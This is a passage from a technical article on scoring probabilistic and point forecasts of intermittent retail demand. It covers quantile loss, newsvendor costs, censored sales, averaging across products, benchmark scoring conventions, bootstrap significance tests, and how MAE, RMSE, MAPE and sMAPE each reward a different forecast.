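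A near-tie also makes the two forecasts hard to distinguish by their losses. On any one day, a forecast of 2 has a loss either 0.2 higher or 1.8 lower than a forecast of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.57 around the average difference of 0.020. If days are independent, the average difference reaches two standard errors only after about 3,400 days, or more than nine years. By the same standard, distinguishing a forecast of 0 from a forecast of 1 takes 67 days.

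### The newsvendor ratio

The weights in the quantile loss have a direct interpretation as costs. In the newsvendor problem, a seller chooses one order for one period before knowing the demand, like a newsagent buying the morning's papers. Pury (2025), in *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem*, traces it back to Edgeworth in 1888. Let each unit short cost $c_u$, typically the lost profit, and each unit left over cost $c_o$. Raising the order from $k$ to $k+1$ then changes the expected cost by

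$$c_o F(k) - c_u\,(1-F(k)) = (c_u+c_o)\left(F(k)-\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}\right)$$

The same step argument applies with the cost ratio $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$ in place of ρ, so the best order is the quantile at that level. This is P90 when each unit short costs nine times as much as each unit left over, and the median when the two cost the same.

Multiplying the expected quantile loss by $(c_u+c_o)/2$ gives the expected cost in money. Suppose that for the example item, each unit short costs \$9 and each unit left over costs \$1. The multiplier is then 5, and ordering one unit a day has an expected cost of \$2.63, compared with \$3.60 for ordering none.

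Because demand is a count, the best order stays the same over a wide range of costs and then jumps. For the example item, the jumps come at the values of $F(k)$:

| Cost of a unit short, relative to a unit left over | Best daily order |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.1 times | 0 |
| 4.1 to 10.1 times | 1 |
| 10.1 to 20.1 times | 2 |

A shop that doesn't know its costs precisely may still know its best order. If it estimates that the ratio is between five and nine, it should order one unit. At a ratio of three, it should hold nothing.

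The two costs need not be the same for every unit. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, describes a wider class of losses for which a quantile is still the best forecast. For counts, these losses give each step from $k$ to $k+1$ its own positive weight. The expected change becomes $2(F(k)-\rho)$ times that weight, so its sign stays the same. A shop might care less about the tenth unit than the first, but P90 would still be the right order if a shortage cost nine times as much as a surplus at every step.

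A fixed cost does change the answer. Anderson, Ho-Nguyen and Radchenko (2025), in *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items*, add a fixed charge for stocking a product, however few units the firm holds. Suppose each sale of the example item brings in \$10 and each unit stocked costs \$1 a day. A missed sale then loses \$9, so the ratio is again nine to one, and under the quantile rule the firm orders one unit. That unit sells on 19.7% of days, so it earns \$1.97 a day on average, or \$0.97 after its own cost. If the fixed charge is more than \$0.97 a day, the firm should not stock the item, even though its P90 is 1. The quantile loss omits this charge, which matters most for slow sellers.

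The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If a firm estimates a product's Poisson rate only from that product's sales, the rate will be zero for any product that has not yet sold, and every quantile of the forecast will be 0. Anderson and colleagues argue that the true rate of such a product is probably above zero, and they estimate it using demand for the firm's other products.

### Sales instead of demand

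The quantile loss compares a forecast with demand, but a shop that runs out of stock records only its sales. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems et al., 2026) points out that a model trained on such records with the ordinary quantile loss does not learn the right quantile, even with unlimited data. High quantiles are affected most, because the largest demands are the most likely to exceed the stock.

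Scoring has the same problem. Suppose a shop stocks one unit of the example item each day, so it records every demand of two or more as 1.

| P90 forecast | Expected loss scored on demand | Expected loss scored on recorded sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.361 |

When scored on sales, a forecast of 1 appears more than three times as accurate as it is. It also appears clearly better than a forecast of 2, though the two nearly tie when scored on demand. The old stock level of one unit caps the demand that can be observed, so a forecast above 1 can only score worse.

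van der Haar and colleagues propose a modified quantile loss that corrects for this when the past order quantities are known, which they usually are in a shop. It relies on demand being unrelated to the amount ordered, once the model has taken account of the information that guided the order. A full shelf that attracted customers would break that assumption. The simpler remedy of leaving out days without stock, which Seeger and colleagues adopt, removes the days on which the shop had nothing to sell but not those on which it sold its last unit early.

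### Reversed weights and how to catch them

The formula is short, but it is easy to get backwards. Salinas and colleagues, in the February 2019 version of the DeepAR preprint, print the loss in a form equivalent to

$$2(q-y)\left(\rho\, I_{q>y}-(1-\rho)\,I_{q\le y}\right)$$

where $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is too high, the first term applies and each surplus unit costs 2ρ. When it is too low, each missing unit costs 2(1 − ρ). These are the right weights in the wrong places. Seeger and colleagues print them correctly, with $y-q$ in front and ρ attached to the case $y>q$.

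Taken literally, the preprint's formula at ρ = 0.9 is the correct loss for level 0.1, so its expected value is lowest at the 10th percentile, which is 0 for the example item. A forecast of zero would have an expected loss of 0.08 and the true P90 an expected loss of 1.49, and the formula would wrongly rank the zero forecast far ahead. At ρ = 0.5 the two weights are equal and the mistake has no effect.

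The error is probably confined to the printed formula. On the monthly car-parts data, the preprint reports the same average P90 losses as Seeger and colleagues for the two methods that both papers compare with a negative binomial baseline. Exponential smoothing has 1.04 times the baseline's loss, and the state space model has 1.06 times. The later paper may have reused the earlier figures, so this agreement is not conclusive. Anyone who copied the formula into code would still get the wrong scores.

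Swapping the forecast and the actual demand in a function call has the same effect as reversing the weights. This is an easy mistake because sources order the two differently. The manual for `scores` puts the forecast first in its formula, while *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* puts the observation first. Passing the arguments by name, as the manual does in its examples, avoids the problem.

A few small tests catch these errors:

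1. At level 0.9, score a demand of 1 against a forecast of 0. The answer should be 1.8, or 0.9 if the software omits the factor 2. Reversed weights or swapped arguments give 0.2 or 0.1.
2. At level 0.5, compare the average loss with the mean absolute error of the same forecasts. They should be equal, and a loss of half the size means that the factor 2 is missing. This test cannot detect reversed weights.
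3. Score the ten-day run at level 0.9 with constant forecasts of 0 and 1. The averages should be 0.72 and 0.52. Reversed weights give 0.08 and 1.48.

The third test is worth running on real data too. For any list of past demands, the list's own 90th percentile should have the lowest average P90 loss of any constant forecast, or tie for it. If zero has the lowest loss for a product that sells on half of all days, the weights are almost certainly swapped.

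## Averaging losses over products and periods

A test on 1,000 products over 28 days produces 28,000 quantile losses for each model and quantile level. To compare models, a forecaster combines these losses into one number, and the choice of average determines which products influence that number most. In the formulas below, $L_{it}$ is the loss for product $i$ in period $t$, $y_{it}$ is the demand, and the test covers $N$ products and $H$ periods.

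### Plain averages and division by total demand

The simplest choice is the plain average:

$$\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i,t}L_{it}$$

Seeger and colleagues calculate P50 and P90 risk by averaging losses across products, with one loss per product for total demand over a span of time. The average is in units of product, so a loss of 2 is low for an item that sells 40 a day and very high for one that sells once a month.

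Salinas and colleagues divide the total loss by total demand instead, which makes data sets easier to compare:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,t}L_{it}}{\sum_{i,t}y_{it}}$$

They call this the ρ-risk. Most later papers call it the weighted quantile loss and average it over several levels, as *TimeRSI* (2026) does. Total demand is the same for every model, so dividing by it never changes which model scores best on a single data set. The division also gives the all-zeros forecast a fixed value of 2ρ, or 1.8 at level 0.9. The Amazon paper *Goldilocks* gives 0.9 instead because its loss omits the factor of 2.

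Both formulas favour models that do well on fast sellers, whose losses in units are larger. Salinas and colleagues found that sales of Amazon's products roughly follow a power law, with a few products selling thousands of times as much as most others. Losses on a handful of products can therefore determine which model scores best.

The weighted loss is undefined when total demand is zero, which is unlikely for a whole catalogue but common for one slow seller. The example item has a 21% chance of selling nothing in a week. Losses and demand should therefore be summed over all products before dividing.

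### Scaling by each product's own history

The scaled quantile loss divides each product's average loss by a measure of how much its demand varied in the past:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_t L_{it}\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_{it}-y_{i,t-m}|$$

Here $T$ is the length of the product's history, and the divisor $a_i$ is the average error of a forecast that repeats the demand from $m$ periods earlier. The seasonal period $m$ might be 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern, or 1 to compare neighbouring days. Dividing by $a_i$ gives slow sellers more weight in the average, because a product's influence no longer grows with its sales.

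The scaled loss is unreliable when past demand hardly varied. According to AutoGluon, it is undefined for a constant series, which includes any product that has never sold. For a nearly constant series, it can be very large. If a product sold one unit on one day in the middle of a year, then with $m$ = 1 its $a_i$ is 2/364, or 0.0055. Under-forecasting by one unit at level 0.9 then gives a scaled loss of 328, when typical values are around 1. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, checked that their tasks did not have this problem. Anyone scoring a catalogue of slow sellers needs to make the same check and report how many products they drop.

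The formulas for the scaled loss published by AutoGluon and by Shchur and colleagues sum over quantile levels, but AutoGluon's code averages over them. With nine levels, a program that followed the formula would return nine times the value that AutoGluon's code returns.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose a shop sells the slow-selling example item and a fast seller whose daily demand is Poisson with mean 40. Their true P90s are 1 and 48, respectively. Model A forecasts 0 and 48, and Model B forecasts 1 and 45.

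The table also uses a naive baseline that repeats the previous day's demand. When days are independent, this forecast is too high as often as too low, so its expected quantile loss equals $a_i$ at every level. With $m$ = 1, $a_i$ is 7.13 for the fast seller and 0.70 for the slow one.

| P90 measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on the fast seller | 2.29 | 2.61 | A |
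| Expected loss on the slow seller | 0.72 | 0.53 | B |
| Plain average | 1.50 | 1.57 | A |
| Total loss divided by total demand | 0.074 | 0.078 | A |
| Average scaled loss | 0.68 | 0.56 | B |
| Scaled loss weighted by sales value, equal prices | 0.33 | 0.37 | A |
| Total loss divided by the baseline's total loss | 0.38 | 0.40 | A |
| Geometric mean of each product's ratio to the baseline | 0.58 | 0.53 | B |

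Model B's mistake adds 0.32 to the loss on the fast seller, and model A's adds 0.19 to the loss on the slow one. But model A's mistake is proportionally larger, raising the loss by 37% compared with 14% for model B's. Model A therefore scores better than model B if losses are averaged in units, but worse if they are averaged as proportions.

If the cost of a missed unit and the cost of a leftover unit are each the same for every product, the plain average is proportional to the firm's cost and A is the better model. The scaled loss makes more sense when the goal is to test how well a model handles different kinds of demand.

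The ranking also depends on the mix of products. With two slow sellers for every fast one, B would also win on the plain average. With sales-value weights and one product of each kind, B would win only if the slow seller's price were more than about 16 times the fast seller's.

### The M5 uncertainty score

The M5 competition weighted losses by sales value. Entrants in its uncertainty track forecast nine quantiles of Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. *The M5 Uncertainty competition* lists these as the median and the endpoints of four central intervals: 50% (0.25 and 0.75), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995). The 0.9 quantile is not included, so an M5 score includes the P50 loss but not the P90 loss.

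Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, set out the score, which amounts to

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\frac{1}{a_i}\left(\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t}\ell_{u_j}(y_{it},q_{it})\right)$$

where $u_j$ is the $j$-th level, $\ell$ is the quantile loss without the factor 2, and $a_i$ uses $m$ = 1. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain two details for the competition's other track, which scored point forecasts. The scaling there starts at a product's first sale, because many products entered the shops after the data began. Earlier zeros would shrink the divisor and inflate the scaled loss. The weight $w_i$, which both tracks share, depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data.

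The 42,840 series include sales of each product in each store and eleven levels of totals, up to all of Walmart's sales in the data. Each of the twelve levels has one twelfth of the total weight, so the single series of overall sales has as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series together. A product-store series with no sales in those 28 days has no weight, even if the product sells in the test period. Makridakis and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that a retailer cares most about series that bring in revenue, but the resulting score shows little about how accurate the forecasts are for slow sellers.

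Nasios and Vogklis came third in the uncertainty track without modelling the whole distribution. They took a point forecast as the median and multiplied it by fixed factors to get the other eight quantiles. They chose the factors to minimise the score on the last 28 days of training data. For product-store series, they then adjusted the results using quantiles of past sales.

### Ratios to a baseline and current benchmarks

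Dividing a model's loss by a baseline's makes results comparable across data sets with different units. Within one data set, dividing both average losses by total demand doesn't change their ratio, because the demand cancels. Ratios from papers with different baselines are not comparable. Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial model of Snyder and colleagues as the baseline for car parts and a state space model for Amazon's products.

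To combine ratios $R_1,\dots,R_n$ from $n$ tasks, recent benchmarks take the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n}R_k\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model has half the baseline's loss on one task and twice its loss on another. The geometric mean of the two loss ratios is 1, which is a tie. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline, but swapping the two also gives 1.25, which makes the baseline look worse than the model. Shchur and colleagues point out that the geometric mean also ranks models in the same order whichever baseline is used. It is undefined if the baseline's loss on a task is zero, so they limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

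The main benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 differ mostly in how they combine losses within a task. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which *t0* calls the standard benchmark for pretrained models, reports a figure labelled CRPS. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) explains that this figure approximates CRPS by averaging the weighted quantile loss over a set of levels. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces BOOM, a benchmark of computer monitoring data, follows the same practice. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also uses the weighted loss but takes its summary measures from fev-bench.

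| Benchmark | Loss within a task | Baseline | Summary over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GIFT-Eval* | Weighted quantile loss | Seasonal naive | Geometric mean of ratios over 97 tasks |
| fev-bench | Scaled quantile loss, levels 0.1 to 0.9 | Seasonal naive | Skill score and win rate |
| *WhatIf-Bench* | Weighted quantile loss | Last observed value | Skill score and win rate |

The seasonal naive baseline repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same day last week. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios of the model's loss to the baseline's, so 0.4 means the model's loss is 40% lower on (geometric) average. The win rate is the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower loss.

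The win rate and the skill score can rank models differently. In the main fev-bench results, an ensemble of statistical methods has a higher win rate than the machine learning method CatBoost (45.5% against 34.4%) but a lower skill score (20.7% against 23.0%). CatBoost has the higher skill score because it wins by more or loses by less. The win rate also changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark.

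For slow sellers, the weighted loss has the drawback described above. In a retail task on GIFT-Eval, fast sellers account for most of the total loss, and the geometric mean across tasks does not correct this. The fev-bench software also reports a weighted loss, which, according to *TimeRSI*, it averages over forecast windows. A window with little demand has a small divisor, so it can dominate the average.

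A naive baseline is also easy to beat on intermittent demand. For the example item, repeating the last value has an expected P50 loss of 0.70, while always forecasting zero has a loss of 0.40 and therefore a skill score of 43%.

### Which periods to score

A result from one period may reflect a holiday or a promotion more than the models' accuracy. The usual remedy is to repeat the forecast from several starting dates and average the losses. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 windows for data sets with fewer than 10 series and up to 10 windows for those with 10 to 2,000. Larger data sets get one window, to save computation, so the biggest retail collections have no averaging across windows to offset an unusual month. The M5 test also used a single 28-day window, which included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals.

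Forecasters can choose which periods to average over using anything they know in advance, such as the calendar or planned promotions, but choosing them by the demand that occurred makes the score misleading. *Weighted scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python package scoringrules, calls this the forecaster's dilemma and cites a 2011 proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that weighting a score by the outcome can give a false distribution a better score than the true one.

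For intermittent demand, the most tempting version of this mistake is to drop days without sales. On days when the example item sells, the 90th percentile of sales is 4 units. If the test covers only those days, a constant forecast of 4 has an expected P90 loss of 0.79, compared with 1.85 for the correct forecast of 1. Over all days, the forecast of 4 has an expected loss of 0.80, which is worse than 0.53 for the correct forecast and 0.72 for a forecast of zero.

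### Stock-outs and censored demand

Days without stock need special treatment, since zero sales on such a day don't measure demand. Salinas and colleagues warn of a downward spiral if a model treats these zeros as zero demand. Its forecasts fall, the firm orders less, and the product runs out more often. But they omitted results with stock-outs from their paper because the adjusted measures are hard to compare across studies.

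When computing their measures, Seeger and colleagues left days without stock out of each total. They also left out any product that was in stock for less than 80% of the span. These rules removed a lot of data, because Amazon's products were in stock on only 71% to 73% of days. During training, the model treated days without stock as missing.

The next table gives their results on Amazon sales as ratios to the loss of a negative binomial model. The 12-week total starts three weeks after the forecast date. "Features" are inputs such as holidays and price changes.

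| Products and model | P90: 8-week total | P90: 12-week total | P90: single weeks | P50: 8-week total | P50: 12-week total | P50: single weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and medium sellers: exponential smoothing | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Fast and medium sellers: state space, no features | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Fast and medium sellers: state space with features | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
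| All products: state space, no features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| All products: state space with features | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The state space model with features has a lower loss than the baseline in every column, but most of the improvement comes from the features. Whether exponential smoothing beats the baseline depends on the period and quantile level. Its P90 loss is 25% lower than the baseline's for the 12-week total but 13% higher for single weeks, and its P50 loss for the 12-week total is 10% higher.

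Adding slow sellers shrinks the gains. For the eight-week P90, the improvement falls from 20% on the fast and medium sellers to 5% on the full set. The fast and medium sellers are only about 7% of the products, but if they accounted for more than a quarter of the baseline's total loss, the model must have done worse than the baseline on the slower products. This would require their average baseline loss to be about four times that of the slower products, which seems likely. Seeger and colleagues don't report the slower products separately.

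Masking tends to remove high-demand days, because those are often the days when products run out. Suppose a shop starts each day with one unit of the example item, and every day it sells out is masked. Only days with zero demand remain, so their P90 is 0. Masking is safe when stock-outs have causes unrelated to demand, such as a late delivery.

*A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps such days as censored observations, which give only a limit on demand. When a product sells out, recorded sales are a lower limit on demand. The paper also treats sales during an unplanned promotion as an upper limit on what demand would have been without the promotion.

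Their measure tests calibration by dividing the forecast distribution into intervals and checking whether each contains the expected share of observations. If recorded sales on a sell-out day fall at the 0.6 quantile of the forecast, true demand lies above that. The measure spreads that observation evenly over the levels from 0.6 to 1, so the interval from 0.8 to 0.9 receives a quarter of it.

Ye and colleagues tested the measure in 500 simulations in which they knew the true demand. In each simulation, they ranked a set of models by true calibration and by four measures computed from censored data. The rank correlation with true calibration (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.74 for their own measure and 0.49 for a standard calibration error adapted for censored data. Without that adaptation, the correlation was −0.22, so models that looked better on recorded sales tended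 to be worse calibrated.

The simulated demand was continuous, with no excess of zeros. The method also assumes that limits on sales are unrelated to demand once the model has accounted for price, promotions and other inputs. The measure doesn't replace a P90 loss. The paper proposes a corrected quantile loss for training, but that loss takes its weights from the fitted model's own distribution, so it would score two models by different rules.

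These corrections all require a record of stock-outs. In the two data sets that Ye and colleagues took from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, 19% to 20% of records were capped by stock. They point out that two public retail collections, M5 and Favorita, don't record stock-outs. Scores on those collections therefore compare forecasts with sales, and nobody can tell how many of the zeros were due to stock-outs.

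### Judging whether a difference is more than noise

Two models face the same demand, so their losses rise and fall together. The right quantity to test is therefore the difference in loss for each product and period:

$$d_{it}=L_{it}^{A}-L_{it}^{B}$$

For the example item, the daily P90 losses of forecasts of 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 1.49 and 1.13, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.57. Treating the two sets of losses as unrelated would more than triple the standard error, and offsetting that would take about eleven times as much data.

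Results from the M5 point-forecast track show the same effect. Nasios and Vogklis scored their models on three 28-day windows with a squared-error measure, where lower is better. Two versions of one tree-based method scored 0.474 and 0.470 in the first window, 0.641 and 0.671 in the second, and 0.652 and 0.661 in the third. Their scores changed by up to 0.20 between windows but never differed by more than 0.03 within a window. One neural network was far behind both in the first window, at 0.715, and ahead of both in the second, at 0.577. A test on either of these windows alone would have given a clear but possibly wrong ranking.

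Pairing doesn't make the differences independent. If a model underestimates a product on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday. The variant item from an earlier section, which keeps one sales rate for a whole fortnight, gives an exact example. The difference in P90 loss between forecasts of 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.51 between any two days. For $n$ differences with a common correlation $c$, the variance of their average is

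$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

where σ² is the variance of one difference. With $n$ = 14 and $c$ = 0.51 the bracket equals 7.6, so a fortnight of data is worth fewer than two independent days. A standard error that treated all 14 days as independent would be too small by a factor of 2.8.

Resampling whole products takes care of this. The method is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the data:

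1. For each product, keep both models' losses for all periods together, along with the demand.
2. Draw $N$ products at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the chosen average for both models on the drawn products, including any division by total demand, and record the difference.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences.

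If this range excludes zero, the difference is probably not due to the particular products in the test. When a few fast sellers account for most of the total loss, the range will be wide because it depends on how often they are drawn.

Products also share holidays, weather and promotions, and resampling by product does not account for that. By the formula above, if the loss differences of 1,000 products have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, they carry as much information as about 20 independent products, and adding more products from the same month provides almost no more. It is better to test on more windows, spread over the year, and see whether the same model wins in most of them.

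Shchur and colleagues resample whole tasks to test whether a ranking would hold for a different choice of data sets. In their results, Chronos-2 leads all the other models by a clear margin. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 have skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2%, and their intervals overlap so much that either could be second. This method treats tasks as independent, so it would give intervals that are too narrow on a benchmark that reuses one data set for several horizons.

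Choosing the best of many models by validation score adds another source of error, because the winner's score is partly due to luck. In the M5 point-forecast track, Makridakis and colleagues report that 415 of 5,507 teams beat the strongest benchmark with their final submissions. Another 257 had made a submission that would have beaten it but chose a different one, probably because of misleading validation scores.

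## Point accuracy measures and the forecast each one rewards

Many forecasting methods give a single number for each period instead of a distribution, and forecasters usually score it with a simple measure of its distance from actual demand. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 2007 survey of businesses in which 44% of respondents used percentage errors, 36% absolute errors and 9% squared errors. Each measure has a different best forecast, even for the same distribution of demand.

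### Six common measures

For forecasts $f_t$ and demands $y_t$ over $H$ periods, the four unscaled measures are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1H\sum_t|y_t-f_t| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_t(y_t-f_t)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac1H\sum_t\frac{|y_t-f_t|}{y_t} \qquad \text{sMAPE}=\frac1H\sum_t\frac{2\,|y_t-f_t|}{y_t+f_t}$$

The names stand for mean absolute error, root mean squared error, mean absolute percentage error and its "symmetric" version.

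The other two measures are scaled by past changes in demand, like the scaled quantile loss. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the MAE divided by the same $a_i$. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it as the standard measure because many older ones break down in common situations. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the M5 point-forecast track used, is the equivalent for squared errors:

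$$\text{RMSSE}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{b}}$$

Here $b$ is the average squared change in demand from one period to the next over the product's history. Papers sometimes use these names for different formulas. In *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020) give a formula for RMSSE that has no square root and uses absolute changes in the denominator, so their figures aren't comparable with M5 scores.

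### The best forecast under each measure

The MAE is the P50 loss, so the median minimises it. For squared error, the expected value splits into two parts:

$$E(Y-f)^2=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(E(Y)-f)^2$$

The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when $f$ is the mean. Scaling changes neither result, because the divisors in MASE and RMSSE depend only on past demand.

A percentage error is an absolute error weighted by $1/y$, so errors on small demands count more. The best forecast is therefore the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each count $k$ is multiplied by $1/k$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median. The same argument does not work for sMAPE because its weight also depends on the forecast. The best forecast under sMAPE has no simple description, so a forecaster has to search for it numerically.

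Gneiting calls a measure $S$ consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if forecasting that feature always gives the lowest expected score. If $t$ is the feature's value for a distribution $F$, then for every $F$ and every other forecast $x$

$$E_F\,S(t,Y)\le E_F\,S(x,Y)$$

The measure is strictly consistent if no other forecast does as well. Squared error is one of many measures that are consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, they all have the form

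$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where φ is a convex function. Choosing $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(x)=x\log x$ gives half the Poisson deviance, which penalises large misses less steeply. A zero forecast has infinite deviance if a sale follows, so this measure strongly discourages forecasting zero for a product that might sell.

A simulation by Gneiting shows how a mismatch between the forecast and the measure can penalize an informed forecaster. A statistician who knows how a volatile asset price behaves forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. If the statistician uses the same knowledge to report the median instead, the error falls to 0.86.

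Kolassa made the same argument to forecasters in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition. The argument applies to choosing between models as well as to fitting them. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) points out that a forecaster who picks the model with the lowest MAE is picking the one whose forecasts are closest to the median.

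### Three forecasts for the example item

The table gives the long-run scores of constant daily forecasts equal to the example item's median (0), mean (0.4) and P90 (1). The MASE divisor is again 0.70.

| Measure | Forecast 0 | Forecast 0.4 | Forecast 1 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.400 | 0.642 | 1.005 | 0 |
| MASE | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0 |
| RMSE | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
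| RMSSE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| MAPE, days without demand dropped | 100% | 71% | 29% | 1 |
| sMAPE, 0/0 counted as 0 | 0.39 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 0 |
| sMAPE, 0/0 dropped | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1 |

Each of the three forecasts is best under at least one measure. Their RMSEs differ little because the variance of demand, 1.2, makes up most of the mean squared error of each forecast.

### What zeros do to percentage errors

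MAPE is undefined on days without demand, and the usual fix is to drop them. For the example item, this leaves only the 20% of days with a sale. On those days, 1 is the most common count and has the largest weight, so it makes up 76% of the reweighted distribution and is the best forecast under MAPE. Forecasting 1 unit every day gives a total of 365 units a year for a product that sells 146.

Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, warns that MAPE biases forecasts downward. This is true for demand that is never zero. For example, if a product has Poisson demand averaging 40 a day, the best forecast under MAPE is 39. But for very slow sellers the bias is upward, because once zeros are excluded, the best MAPE forecast for a count is always at least 1.

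Dropping periods with zero demand can also leave nothing to score. Türkmen and colleagues test most of their data sets on the last six periods and average the percentage errors over the periods with demand. The example item has a 27% chance of no demand over six days, in which case the average is 0/0. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at leading machine learning conferences still use MAPE on unsuitable series because their authors regard it as a generic error measure.

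sMAPE is defined on a day without demand as long as the forecast is positive, but its value is then always 2, the maximum. A forecast of 0.01 units and a forecast of 100 units get the same score. With any positive forecast, the example item's sMAPE is therefore at least 1.61, which leaves little room for good and bad forecasts to differ.

sMAPE also falls in a narrow range on the Royal Air Force spare-parts data in Türkmen and colleagues, where demands are 8.75 months apart on average. The 12 probabilistic models have sMAPE values from 1.926 to 1.949, while their P90 losses range from 2.35 to 3.30.

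When the actual value and the forecast are both zero, sMAPE is 0/0, and the ranking of forecasts depends on how the software handles it. Counting 0/0 as a perfect score makes zero by far the best forecast for the example item, while dropping those days makes it the worst. Türkmen and colleagues can't have counted 0/0 as perfect, since their all-zeros forecast has an sMAPE of exactly 2. A paper that reports sMAPE on intermittent demand needs to state how it handles 0/0.

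### Scoring the mean with a measure for the median

A common mistake is to average sampled trajectories and score the mean with every point measure. For the example item, a perfect model's mean forecast has an MAE of 0.642, which is 61% higher than the MAE of either its median forecast or an all-zeros forecast. The excess error comes entirely from summarizing the trajectories by their mean instead of their median.

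Türkmen and colleagues used the mean of 250 trajectories for all their point measures, including MAPE and sMAPE. They left out MASE because a zero forecast often scored better on it than any of their models. Had they used the median instead, a model with the right distribution would at worst have tied with a zero forecast on average.

In Türkmen and colleagues' M5 results, MAPE and RMSE favor different models. The model with the lowest MAPE (0.532) has an RMSE of 3.255, 47% higher than the RMSE of TSB, a simple smoothing method with a MAPE of 0.598. A model that forecasts too much could produce this pattern, because MAPE doesn't count the extra units on the days it drops. The paper doesn't report bias, so readers can't confirm this from the tables.

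The remedy is to take a different summary of the same trajectories for each measure:

- For MAE and MASE, take the median.
- For RMSE and RMSSE, take the mean.
- For MAPE with zeros dropped, keep only the positive sampled counts, give each a weight of one over its value, and take the weighted median.
- For sMAPE, compute the average score of each candidate forecast against the sampled counts and keep the candidate with the lowest.

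In the earlier sample of eight zeros, a 1 and a 4, MAPE gives the 1 a weight of 1 and the 4 a weight of 0.25, so the weighted median is 1.

The R package scoringutils automatically pairs each error measure with the point forecast it rewards, scoring the absolute error of the median and the squared error of the mean as separate measures (Bosse, 2025, *Scoring rules in scoringutils*). *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) likewise converts each forecast mean into a Poisson median before computing the MAE.

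Two nearly identical count forecasts can have different medians, as Tichy and colleagues also note. A Poisson median, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 when the mean passes 0.693. For burstier demand, the jump comes at a much higher mean. With the example item's size parameter of 0.2, the median stays at 0 until mean demand reaches 6.2 units a day.

Medians also don't add up across products or shops, just as they don't across days. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through two independent series with the same skewed distribution (a gamma distribution with mean 2):

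| Measure | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two | Best forecast for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

A firm that requires its shop forecasts to sum to its regional forecast should therefore score both with squared error.

### The error that Poisson noise leaves

Even a perfect forecast of the mean has an error, because demand varies around it. As with any mean forecast, the expected absolute error is twice the expected surplus. For Poisson demand with mean μ, this is

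$$E|Y-\mu| = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor\mu\rfloor}(\mu-k)\,P(Y=k)$$

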